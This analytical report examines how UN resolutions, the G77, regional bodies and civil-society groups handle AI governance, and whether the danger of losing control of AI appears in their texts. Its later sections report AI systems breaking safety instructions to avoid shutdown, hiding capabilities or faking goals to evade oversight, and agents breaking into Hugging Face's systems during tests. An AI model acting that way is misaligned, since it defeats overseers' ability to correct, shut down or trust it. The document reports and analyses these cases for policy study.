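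### Why the advisers did not propose an agency

In one sentence of its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that no one understands AI's inner workings "enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". The claim closely resembles a warning about losing control of AI but is weaker, because being unable to control everything a chatbot writes is different from being unable to switch it off. The members used it to argue for worldwide governance, and in the next sentence they complained that nobody holds decision-makers accountable for using systems they don't understand.

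The members addressed extinction directly but briefly. During their consultations they had met people who expected boundless benefits and others who feared "division and unemployment, and even extinction". They wrote that they did not know which future was more likely, and so had focused on "near-term opportunities and risks". This is the clearest explanation in any of these documents of why extinction is mostly missing from them.

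They made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel to report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. A twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and other interested parties.
3. An exchange for technical standards.
4. A network of centres for capacity-building.
5. A global fund for AI, to put "a floor under the AI divide".
6. A framework for the data used to train AI.
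7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

Capacity-building and the fund are development measures, while the panel and the dialogue could serve either agenda. The panel would publish quarterly digests on how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, but could also issue special reports when new risks emerged. The dialogue would let governments voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies.

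Guterres had welcomed the idea of an agency in 2023, and some of the organisations the advisers consulted wanted a body with "muscle and teeth". The advisers declined to propose one. They thought that nobody had yet made the case for an agency that could verify and enforce rules, and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". Some commenters on the interim report had also pointed out that enforcement requires treaty obligations, and there were none. The advisers wanted something the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

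They also thought the comparison with nuclear power had limits. The IAEA rests on a bargain in which countries share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees that they will not use it to make weapons. Inspectors can check this because nuclear material is scarce and states control much of it. Private companies as well as states control AI, and AI-based weapons are likely to be cheap and easy to hide.

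Superintelligence finally appears a few pages from the end, where the advisers list developments that might justify creating an agency after all. These include the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" and signs of "superintelligence", which the advisers did not see in the AI of 2024. They wrote that experts should keep watch until then, and that the scientific panel could commission research on the question.

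Just before listing these thresholds, the advisers observed that AI is so fast, autonomous and opaque that governments which wait for a threat to appear may find that "any response will come too late". If so, waiting for a superintelligence to appear before negotiating a treaty is a poor plan. The advisers' answer was continued scientific assessment, which helps only if scientists see the danger early and governments act on their findings.

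### The four negotiated texts

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI. The United States drafted it under the title "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". It covers only non-military AI.

The resolution has "safe" in its title, but governments described the risks of AI largely in terms of development. Badly designed or misused AI could hold back the Sustainable Development Goals, widen digital divides, entrench bias and discrimination, damage the integrity of information and undermine human rights. Accidents and malicious actors come at the end of the list. Much of this resembles what the American delegate had told the Security Council eight months earlier, before the Advisory Body existed, which suggests that the drafters built on an existing American position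 rather than starting from Guterres's warning and removing it.

The resolution includes real safety measures. It encourages countries to test and evaluate AI systems before deployment, manage risks throughout a system's life and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. It also promotes human oversight, but its main example is a person reviewing an automated decision, so this provision has the same limits as UNESCO's principle. Testing before release might help more with an agent that acts outside its instructions.

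China led the next resolution, 78/311, "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence", which the Assembly adopted that July. It covers training, technology transfer, joint research and a fair and open business environment, again only for civilian AI. A year earlier China's delegate had asked for both a pause button and equal access. His government took the request for equal access to the Assembly, where it could count on wide support. The resolution doesn't include a pause button, but a text on capacity-building was an unlikely place for one, so the omission doesn't prove that China had changed its mind.

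The third text, the Global Digital Compact, is a broad agreement on digital technology that world leaders adopted in September 2024. It comes closest to the concerns of 2023. Governments recognised that emerging technologies create new risks for humanity, some not yet fully known, and that people need to oversee technology "in ways that advance sustainable development" and human rights. The unknown risks could include loss of control. The Compact's sentence also makes development part of the purpose of oversight.

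The dates make it unlikely that anyone cut the Advisory Body's remarks on superintelligence from the Compact. According to slides by the UN AI Advisory Body, its final report appeared on 19 September, when the Compact's wording was all but settled, and leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September. Sweden and Zambia, which led the negotiations, had included a scientific panel and a global dialogue in their first draft that April. Some of the advisers' ideas must have reached the negotiators early, since the Compact mentions their proposal for a global fund. But the negotiators were working mainly from the interim report and the consultations around it.

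The fate of the seven recommendations is more revealing:

- **Panel and dialogue:** governments committed to both, with the details to follow.
- **Global fund:** they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options", taking the recommendation into account.
- **AI office:** they asked for a proposal for an office to coordinate the UN's digital work in general.

The fund, the recommendation that would have moved money to poorer countries, was reduced to a request for options, which suggests that development was not simply pushing safety aside. The two proposals that survived best were a group of scientists to assess risks and a place to discuss their reports. Both cost little and neither binds anybody, but the first gave the UN a body that could write about loss of control.

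The Compact labels its commitments with the development goals they are meant to serve. The panel and the dialogue both carry the label "SDG 17", the goal on partnerships, where a reader searching for existential risk is unlikely to look.

In August 2025 the Assembly settled the details of the panel and the dialogue in resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 members would serve in their personal capacity, cover only non-military AI and produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Governments described the purpose of the dialogue largely in development terms, as helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides. The dialogue's themes include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software.

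The non-military limit leaves autonomous weapons to other UN forums, which had been discussing them for years. The boundary is awkward because the same model can write software for a bank and for an army, and the panel may study only the civilian uses. Loss of control over a commercial model is still within the panel's mandate.

The four texts treat part of the worry about control as a matter of human oversight and do not address the rest. Only an earlier draft with an explicit warning about uncontrollable AI could show that such a warning was replaced.

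Delegates still spoke of existential threats when the Security Council debated AI again in September 2025. Speakers said that its misuse or weaponisation "could also pose an existential threat to humanity", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. They were describing a danger from people who use AI badly, whereas Zeng had been talking about a system with reasons of its own, or at least with no reason to keep people alive.

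### Trade, human development and labour

Three UN organisations that study economies and work also published large reports on AI in 2025. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) devoted its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* to inclusive AI. The report projected a global AI market of 4.8 trillion dollars by 2033. It warned that AI could affect 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, and that a few companies and countries would collect most of the gains unless governments acted. UNCTAD had made a similar argument before ChatGPT's effects were clear. At the 2023 meeting of the UN Security Council, Russia's delegate cited an earlier edition for the claim that rich countries would benefit most from digital technologies.

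The 2025 edition also includes the count of 118 countries outside the major discussions on governing AI, which the UN's scientific panel later cited. The UN AI Advisory Body had published the same count in 2024. Its staff checked which governments had signed up to seven international initiatives, including the OECD's principles and the G7's work on AI. Seven countries belonged to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 that belonged to none included 48 of Africa's 54 countries, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but no countries in the Western group.

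The count measures signatures, so a government among the 118 could still have joined in a discussion. It also excludes regional agreements, UNESCO's Recommendation and the Assembly's own resolutions. Two of the seven initiatives were the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, where the main subject was the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Most developing countries had no part in either declaration, so for them the AI divide included unequal access to discussions about losing control of AI.

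The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, titled "A Matter of Choice", argues that people's decisions, more than the technology, will determine how AI affects their lives. In its survey, half the respondents thought AI could automate their jobs, but six in ten expected it to create new opportunities for them. The report's argument is a useful reply to anyone who treats mass unemployment as inevitable. But it assumes that people will keep the power to decide, which those worried about losing control of AI doubt.

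The International Labour Organization (ILO) has a narrower focus. Its researchers estimate how many of the tasks in each occupation generative AI could do. In 2025 they found that about one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure, and that jobs are more likely to change than to disappear. The UN AI Advisory Body had already drawn the same conclusion from the ILO's earlier work. Women are more exposed than men, particularly in rich countries, where they hold more of the clerical jobs.

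None of the three reports makes the loss of control over advanced AI a main subject. That is unsurprising for the ILO, which was studying clerical tasks. The omission matters more for UNCTAD and UNDP, which set out to describe AI's future for whole societies. But as with UNESCO, their choice of subject doesn't show how likely their economists think a catastrophe is.

| Document | Loss of control | Bias | Jobs | Divides |
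|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guterres to the Security Council, July 2023 | "Existential risks", attributed to AI's creators | AI can amplify it | Only a passing mention of work | AI should bridge them |
| UN AI Advisory Body, final report, 2024 | Nobody can fully control outputs; superintelligence might justify an agency | A documented problem | More help than replacement in the near term | A fund and a capacity-building network |
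| Resolution 78/265, 2024 | Human oversight, testing and accidents | A risk to prevent | Help for affected workers | A central concern |
| Resolution 78/311, 2024 | Not a subject | Not a main subject | Training and skills | The main subject |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Unknown risks to humanity; human oversight | More representative data | Digital skills | A central concern |
| Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Human oversight as a theme for the dialogue | Covered by the theme of human rights | Covered by social and economic effects | An aim of the dialogue |
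| UNCTAD report, 2025 | Not a main subject | A secondary subject | 40% of jobs affected | The main subject |
| UNDP report, 2025 | Not a main subject | One concern among several | People expect both automation and new work | A central concern |
| ILO study, 2025 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | One worker in four exposed | Exposure differs by income and sex |

A mandate's wording did not determine what the people working under it wrote. Resolution 79/325 gives the panel a mandate to assess "risks" but does not name any. This general wording allowed the panel's members to take up loss of control in 2026.

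## What do the G77 and regional bodies want from AI governance, and where does loss of control stand in it?

Kenya spoke for the G77 during eight months of negotiations on resolution 79/325. When the General Assembly adopted it in August 2025, Iraq, which then chaired the Group, warned other countries not to mistake flexibility for a willingness to give up core priorities. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) put capacity-building "first and foremost" among those priorities.

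The G77 has more than 130 members, about two-thirds of the UN General Assembly. China supports the Group but does not consider itself a member, hence the name "the Group of 77 and China". Eight of the Group's texts on technology or AI, issued between September 2023 and July 2026, contain nothing about people losing control of AI. At least some members knew of the danger, since Mozambique and Ecuador had raised it in the Security Council in July 2023.

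### The Group's statements since 2023

Two months after that debate, G77 leaders met in Havana for a summit on science, technology and innovation. The *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023) has 47 paragraphs and mentions AI once, at the end of a paragraph about digital divides and affordable internet access. The same paragraph reaffirms the goal of an "inclusive, people-centered and development-oriented information society", a phrase from the 2003 summit with two terms swapped.

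The G77 had been using the phrase for twenty years and added AI to the end of the paragraph, which supports the view that the development language came from a separate agenda. The group also continued to refer to the 2003 texts. In February 2024 Uganda, speaking for the G77, asked for the Global Digital Compact to mention the summit. In January 2025 Iraq, also speaking for the group, asked that the use of AI take account of the summit's Declaration of Principles.

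The leaders in Havana were blunter about access. They rejected "technological monopolies", opposed any restriction on developing countries' access to information technology, and asked for "preferential access" to advanced technologies. They also condemned sanctions. Cuba, the host, has been under an American embargo since the 1960s, but Uganda repeated the complaint in 2024 and Uruguay did so in 2026.

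| Date | Occasion | What the G77 stressed | What it said about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Havana summit | Digital divides, technology transfer | AI should be "ethical, reliable, and more equitable" |
| February 2024 | Talks on the Compact | Equal participation, a leading role for the UN | The section on a safe digital space should mention digital literacy and discrimination |
| January 2025 | First talks on the panel and Dialogue | The digital divide | AI should be "reliable, explainable, ethical" |
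| August 2025 | Adoption of resolution 79/325 | Capacity-building | Countries should use AI "responsibly" |
| January 2026 | First consultations on the Dialogue | Fair access, financing, technology transfer | Much the same words as in January 2025 |
| April 2026 | Planning of the Dialogue | Development, financing, the environment | The Dialogue should discuss companies' accountability |
| May 2026 | Thematic sessions in New York | AI divides | Voluntary approaches are not enough for "systemic risks" |
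| July 2026 | The Dialogue in Geneva | Turning principles into practical help | Human oversight is "essential" |

The May 2026 entry is the closest to a demand for tougher safety rules. Uruguay, chairing the G77 that year, said that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks" and called for AI that is lawful and "verifiable". By systemic risks, the Group probably meant the biased algorithms, lack of transparency, surveillance and manipulation discussed in the surrounding sentences, though a researcher worried about loss of control could have used the same words.

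The Group is silent partly because of how it works. Its members range from Singapore to some of the poorest countries in the world, and they have to agree on a statement before the chair can read it out. The analyst Javier Surasky (2024) argues that this variety, along with weak institutions, leaves the G77 with digital positions too vague to act on, though he thinks they could still develop into a common agenda. The Group also reuses agreed language. When it met the Dialogue's organisers in January 2026, its statement included a long sentence about missing infrastructure, connectivity and skills that Iraq had read out a year earlier. A danger that only a few members want to raise is unlikely to get into such a statement, so its absence is weak evidence of what any one government believes.

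The July 2026 statement is harder to explain that way, because the G77 was working from a text that contained the warning about loss of control. Speaking in Geneva, the Group welcomed the scientific panel's *Preliminary Report* and said it confirmed "many of the concerns consistently raised by developing countries". It then reported the findings on concentrated computing power and unequal access, but chose to leave out the entry on loss of control. This may have been a small choice, since delegations with a few minutes to speak pick the findings that support their case.

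The G77 had also sought contact with the scientists. In April it complained that the draft programme left too little time for questions to the panel and asked for other chances to meet the panel's members. Two years earlier, it had suggested that the final report of the UN's AI Advisory Body could feed into the Compact.

### Data, money and a say in safety rules

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation that does research for developing countries and supports them in negotiations, provides much of the detail that the G77 leaves out. Both the G77 and the South Centre told the Geneva meeting that AI is "first and foremost" a development issue.

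The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) starts its list of seven demands with data. Companies have trained models on data from developing countries, and according to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the people who produced it have received little or nothing in return. The South Centre wants governments to treat training data as "a sovereign resource", so that a country can control how companies mine its data and claim a fair share of the benefit.

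The idea of data as a national resource is familiar from oil and minerals, but anyone can copy data, and a government can't easily remove it from a model already trained on it. There is also the question of whose data it is. CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, reports that Southern campaign groups want strong personal data-protection rights and community stewardship of non-personal data. A ministry that treats its citizens' records as a national resource may provide neither.

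The next demand is for finance. The South Centre says developing countries can't raise enough money to compete for the newest chips, so they rely on voluntary help from outside partners, which may leave them dependent in a new way. It wants the UN to set up the Global Fund for AI that the Advisory Body proposed in 2024. The G77 also asked about the fund in April 2026, but by July it was calling for "innovative voluntary financing options", the weaker phrase that governments had put in the Compact. This is a better example of a demand losing force as diplomats reused agreed language than anything the G77 has said about safety.

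The South Centre also asks for mandatory technology transfer, more cooperation among developing countries, and open-source AI, which countries can adapt to their own languages and run without depending on a foreign supplier. Open models also make one kind of control harder, because a developer that finds a dangerous fault in a published model can't recall the copies.

The South Centre's seventh demand covers safety. It wants developing countries to take a substantive part in setting AI standards, "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks", and it wants institutions that can "test, evaluate and verify AI systems". Such institutions would be useful whatever the danger, including a model that hides what it is doing, though the South Centre doesn't mention that danger. In April, when the UN asked organisations to choose up to four of seven themes, the South Centre explained its interest in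 capacity-building, AI's wider implications, human rights and open source. Its paragraph on human rights mentioned access to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI".

### Were developing countries shut out?

The complaint about exclusion is well founded. The usual evidence is the Advisory Body's count of 118 countries outside the main initiatives, but the number of forums is also a problem. Narayanan and Danish (2026) argue in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* that the growing number of high-level AI events has pushed many developing countries' priorities to the margins. A small diplomatic mission can't follow all of them. The G77 encouraged the Dialogue's organisers to keep sessions from overlapping, since many of its delegations are too small to attend two at once, and it asked about travel support and interpreters.

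Developing countries' representation has improved since 2025. India hosted the first AI summit in the global South in February 2026. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel that month by 117 votes to 2, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. Every member state can speak at the Dialogue, but speaking there is not the same as deciding. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News, reports that developing countries were still asking for more influence over the rules in late September.

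Being excluded from writing a safety agenda is a good reason to distrust it, but it explains less well what the G77 chose to talk about. In Geneva, the Group had a universal forum and a scientific report that covered both subjects, and it asked for capacity-building and finance.

### Harms that have already happened

Civil-society groups make this argument more forcefully than governments. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of such groups, sent the UN a submission titled *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* in April 2026. The alliance points to exploited data workers, threats to safety from systems already in use, and "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental AI in countries that have no rules against it. It wants AI governance "grounded in lived realities, rather than shaped primarily by hypothetical future risks".

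The G77 also raises the energy and water that data centres consume, and the mining of critical minerals for AI, often in the global South. The South Centre adds that AI trained mostly on data from rich countries performs worse and gives biased results elsewhere. The submissions mostly state these harms without measuring them, partly because the UN's form has a 300-word limit.

If all of the harms are as bad as the groups say, governments should deal with them, but that does not mean a more severe danger can wait. In the UN's 2024 survey, non-Western experts were more worried than Western experts about loss of control and about most of the other harms, so they did not seem to regard loss of control as a distraction from problems closer to home.

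The word "hypothetical" is also out of date. The Global South Alliance's submission is dated 30 April 2026, and by the end of July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. One can still argue that this intrusion, which people stopped, matters little compared with the exploitation of data workers, but that is now an argument about how much each harm matters.

Some of the disagreement reflects how hopeful people are about AI. In an October 2026 brief summarized on the South Centre's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, Danish (one of the researchers quoted above on AI summits) compared countries' speeches at the UN the previous month. He found that governments in the global South were much more positive about AI's benefits for development, while claims about existential risk had made people elsewhere more nervous. That optimism gives a government a reason to resist a slowdown, even if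 it has no view on how likely a catastrophe is. The South Centre itself is not uncritical of AI. In April it had complained that discussions of AI tended to minimise the technology's downsides.

### Dependence on foreign models

The United States and China have most of the world's computing power, and other countries share the rest very unequally. India had 38,000 AI chips in service by February 2026 and planned to add 24,000 more, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary*. That much hardware gives India choices that most G77 members lack.

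Dependence on foreign AI is the reason for putting development first that leads most directly to loss of control. A government that runs its hospitals or tax office on a foreign model may have no way to inspect it and no power to make its owner withdraw it. If the model behaves in ways nobody intended, the government depends on the company both to warn it and to fix the problem. The G77 has described dependence in terms of markets, industry and culture, without presenting loss of control as another risk. It describes developing countries as "mere consumers", cut off from the most valuable parts of the AI economy, and AI systems as trained on a limited number of languages.

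### Would safety rules restrict access?

The Group also worries that rich countries will use safety as a reason to keep technology to themselves. In May 2026 it said that measures restricting technology flows could widen the AI divide and that governments must examine them carefully.

Nuclear technology is the obvious precedent, although none of the eight G77 texts mentions it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 put into law the bargain that the IAEA polices, and affirmed everyone's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". After India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974, a group of supplier countries agreed on tighter export controls. Many developing countries objected that these controls, which they had no part in writing, withheld civilian technology from states that had kept their side of the bargain.

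The same thing might happen with AI. Suppose governments agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence, and that licences go to companies with a record of safe development. The rule might be sensible, but nearly all the companies that qualified would be American or Chinese. It would bar a laboratory in Nairobi or Jakarta from training such a model just as the laboratory became able to afford it.

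The United States has already shown that it is willing to ration access to AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, with exemptions for a small group of allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it. Because the limits were justified mainly on national security grounds, the episode is strong evidence that a government may restrict exports to much of the world, but weaker evidence that it would do so to prevent loss of control.

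The comparison also has limits. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI are aimed at the handful of companies that train frontier models. Requiring such a company to test its agents before release takes nothing away from Ghana's health ministry, and may protect it. The fear makes more sense for limits on chips or model size than for testing, incident reporting or a requirement that companies be able to shut a system down. The G77 doesn't draw this distinction in its statements.

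*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pakistan backed calls to slow the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". This position is more useful than the G77's because it accepts a restriction and sets a condition that negotiators could try to meet, for instance by combining limits on the largest training runs with guaranteed access to models that have passed their tests.

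### Africa, Southeast Asia and BRICS

African governments endorsed the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, summarizes the strategy as setting benchmarks for data sovereignty, trusted digital infrastructure and ethical use. The South Centre places it within Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan. Neither lists advanced AI among the strategy's main subjects, but both summaries are only a few lines long, so the strategy itself may still cover it. The practical results so far have been in building institutions. By April 2025, 22 member states had begun drafting national strategies in line with the continental one, with the African Union's help. That month, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed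 a 60-billion-dollar fund for AI.

The ITU, a UN agency, discusses loss of control in its 2025 report, but as a topic for diplomacy among scientists. It comes up just before the section on regional partnerships, in a passage on informal dialogues among experts. These include meetings at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing in 2024, where participants called for joint action against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. The ITU says that technical experts from both the global North and South have shared approaches in such dialogues, and that such statements have informed official negotiations.

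Southeast Asia has gone further. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has a voluntary *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which the South Centre describes as friendly to innovation and aimed at helping organisations and governments use AI responsibly. In 2025, when Malaysia chaired the association, its members also set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, discussed the network at a meeting on frontier AI in New Delhi, where he said that even standards that look strong on paper have no impact without an agency able to enforce them.

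Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said at the same meeting that a small state can't dictate the rules when the most powerful systems come from elsewhere, but it can turn research into policy. Her example was air traffic control, where regulators decide how far apart aircraft must be only after extensive research and simulation. She also promised an update of the Singapore Consensus. Singapore and Malaysia both belong to the G77, and both ministers treated frontier safety as a problem for their own countries too. However, their audience had come to hear about that subject, and they may well emphasize other things elsewhere.

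The leaders of BRICS, a group made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and several other countries, issued a statement on the global governance of AI in July 2025. The South Centre cites the statement in support of an inclusive process based at the UN. The Global Digital Justice Forum, another Southern coalition, recommends it for its attention to "development sovereignty" and to AI's social, economic and cultural effects. That September, BRICS foreign ministers called for AI "for good and for all" and for respect for national policies and sovereignty, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) lists closing the development gap and bridging the digital divide among the group's main tasks.

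Unlike the African Union and ASEAN, BRICS has a member, China, with companies near the AI frontier. If China wanted a Southern coalition behind the "pause button" its delegate mentioned in the Security Council in 2023, BRICS would be a natural place to look for one. China's ambassador spoke on bridging AI divides at the Geneva Dialogue, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026).

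Latin American governments promoted ethical AI in their Santiago declaration of October 2023, which drew on UNESCO's Recommendation, a text with no passage on superintelligence. In May 2026 the G77 similarly asked countries to base their analysis of AI's risks on UNESCO's principles. Governments that start from UNESCO's list of ethical issues will mostly repeat it, so a warning about loss of control could be missing from both texts without anyone having removed it.

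### Southern demands for stricter rules

Countries in the global South disagree about AI governance, including who should take part in it. Paraguay voted with the United States against appointing the UN's scientific panel, and Tunisia abstained. Iran had said that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", a demand that Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* treated as a threat to the panel's independence. The G77 as a whole welcomed the Secretary-General's candidates and stressed merit, transparency and diversity.

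Civil-society groups want firmer rules than most of their governments do. The Global South Alliance asked the Dialogue to agree on red lines, uses of AI that governments would prohibit outright, and on how to implement moratoria. Its four chosen themes included safe, secure and trustworthy AI but not capacity-building, though it asked for capacity-building funds elsewhere. The South Centre, which answers to governments, made almost the opposite choice.

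Yet the Alliance also asked the Dialogue to move beyond the "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" of past summits. It draws its red lines from human rights law. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026), issued just before the Geneva meeting, lists remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons, as quoted by Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation based in Malaysia. These are mostly things that people choose to do to others with AI, and a court could in principle order those people to stop.

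According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the list grew later, when groups that attended asked the chairs to add AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, a standard concern of frontier safety researchers. By contrast, CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an international coalition of companies, academics and campaigners, wanted the UN's idea of AI safety to go beyond frontier risks such as nuclear and biological ones and to give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy (CCG and GNI, 2026).

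Some Southern researchers do argue for attention to the most capable systems. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Abungu and Iradukunda, makes that case to the governments that have tended to leave the subject to others. Cecil Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is part of the field that worries about loss of control. At the Indian summit in February 2026, Urvashi Aneja of the research group Digital Futures Lab and others launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. In Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), she starts from a different problem, which is that hospitals and other critical services are adopting AI quickly in places where institutions are weak and the people who study its safety are underrepresented.

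The toughest demands come from the Global Digital Justice Forum. In Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), it complains that a "pro-industry approach" dominates debates about AI safety. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for rapidly growing evidence of harm, and concludes that voluntary commitments have failed. It wants:

- binding standards of public accountability for those who develop and deploy AI;
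- mandatory risk assessments in advance for high-risk systems, and audits after deployment;
- a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for both development and deployment;
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties but richer ones carry more of the burden.

Nothing on this list mentions loss of human control over AI. The measures would still bind frontier companies more tightly than anything the General Assembly has adopted. The precautionary approach could matter a good deal. In its strong form, a company has to show that a system is safe before going ahead, and regulators don't have to wait for proof that it is dangerous. Much of the case for acting early on loss of control rests on the same reasoning.

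The scope of such a rule matters as much as its strictness. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests, before they had been sold. A moratorium on the "sale and use" of high-risk systems, like the one in the joint statement, might well not have covered them. The Forum's precautionary rule also covers development, so it could have applied.

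## How did a warning change between the UN panel's report and the Geneva summary in July 2026?

On 1 July 2026, forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly warned governments that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the experts' report as their common starting point. The meeting's two co-chairs later listed four areas where they saw views converging, but the list did not include losing control of AI.

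The report, the transcripts and the list are all public, so readers can follow the warning from each to the next, which is rarely possible with UN texts on AI.

### What the panel wrote

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report* that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and there is growing evidence that some don't. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognizing when someone is testing them.

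The main text has a three-sentence entry headed "Loss of control", the first of nine entries in a section on AI agents. The panel wrote that the risk grows as people give systems more freedom to act. It also wrote that today's oversight can't adequately manage the risk, because that oversight would miss a system that only pretended to share its developers' goals or hid what it could do.

Two entries later, the panel describes a feedback loop. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress. The panel thought this made loss of control more likely, since it is harder to control systems that "might eventually outsmart humans". I. J. Good made a similar argument in 1965, but the word "superintelligence" appears only once in the body of the report, in a list of things people have meant by "AI".

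Other subjects get much more room:

| Subject | Main findings (8 sections) | Findings by domain (7 domains) |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration and divides | 3 sections | No domain of their own, but a theme in most |
| Human rights, including children's | 1 section | 2 domains |
| Jobs and the economy | Part of a section | 1 domain |
| Loss of control | 1 of 9 entries in the section on agents, and a mention under testing | A few sentences under security and under governance |

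The amount of space given to a topic is a poor guide to how sure the panel was about it. Jobs have their own domain, but the panel could draw no clear conclusion about them. Employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel was far more definite that methods of control are missing.

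However, the entry on loss of control gave readers less to check, because it is the only one of the nine without a reference. In the chapter on domains, the panel supported a similar sentence about retaining control with a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the dangers of superintelligence. *Corrigibility* asks how to design a system that won't resist correction or shutdown, so an idea from the superintelligence literature did reach a UN report directly. But a 2015 paper can't show which methods exist in 2026, and a sceptical diplomat who followed up the reference would have had reason to dismiss it.

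The panel had already partly blended the two vocabularies before any diplomat was involved. In its chapter on security, it listed the prominent risks of misaligned AI as bias, deception, sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) and loss of control. A reader could therefore talk about bias and still be discussing alignment as the panel described it.

The panel also did not say that it would return to the subject. It named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among the likely subjects for its shorter briefs. It did not name loss of control, but it left the list open.

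### How independent is the panel?

The panel's members come from 37 countries, eight of them African. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel first met in March 2026 and wrote its report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

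Iran had wanted governments to keep firm authority over the choice of experts. Another possible concern is that the panel is too close to the UN. Its secretariat is in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and staff from UNESCO, the ITU, the UN human rights office and two other UN bodies served as rapporteurs. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, gave money or in-kind support.

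To protect the panel's independence, members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance. The UN connection is most visible where the panel discussed the UN itself. It started from the "premise" that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this kind, and later called a UN platform a promising place for talks with frontier AI developers. Those passages deserve somewhat less weight. The warning about control is harder to attribute to the UN connection, because none of the agencies involved works mainly on loss of control.

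Bengio sits on the panel, and the panel cited his safety report for its account of misalignment, so the two documents don't independently confirm each other. But the panel's report needed broad agreement, though no member had to endorse every sentence. The other members include specialists in children's rights, languages, robotics and health who had no stake in his earlier conclusions.

### What the consultation could measure

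While the panel was still writing its report, the UN asked for views from outside the panel on what the Dialogue should discuss. It received about 1,600 written contributions, according to *Setting the Scene*, the UN's transcript of the opening session.

The form's question about themes, which allows up to four choices, looks like a vote on priorities. Someone could count the selections and report that one group put safety first and another put capacity-building first.

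Even if governments ticked capacity-building most often, while companies, researchers and campaigners ticked safety, their answers to this question wouldn't show that governments worry less about dangerous AI.

- It asked for priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", as the OECD's copy of the form shows. A health ministry that is frightened of frontier AI but has no influence over the companies that build it might sensibly tick capacity-building, where it can do something.
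- Respondents didn't rank their choices. The most popular theme could be everybody's fourth choice.
- "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers biased hiring software as well as runaway agents, so a tick doesn't reveal which danger the respondent had in mind.
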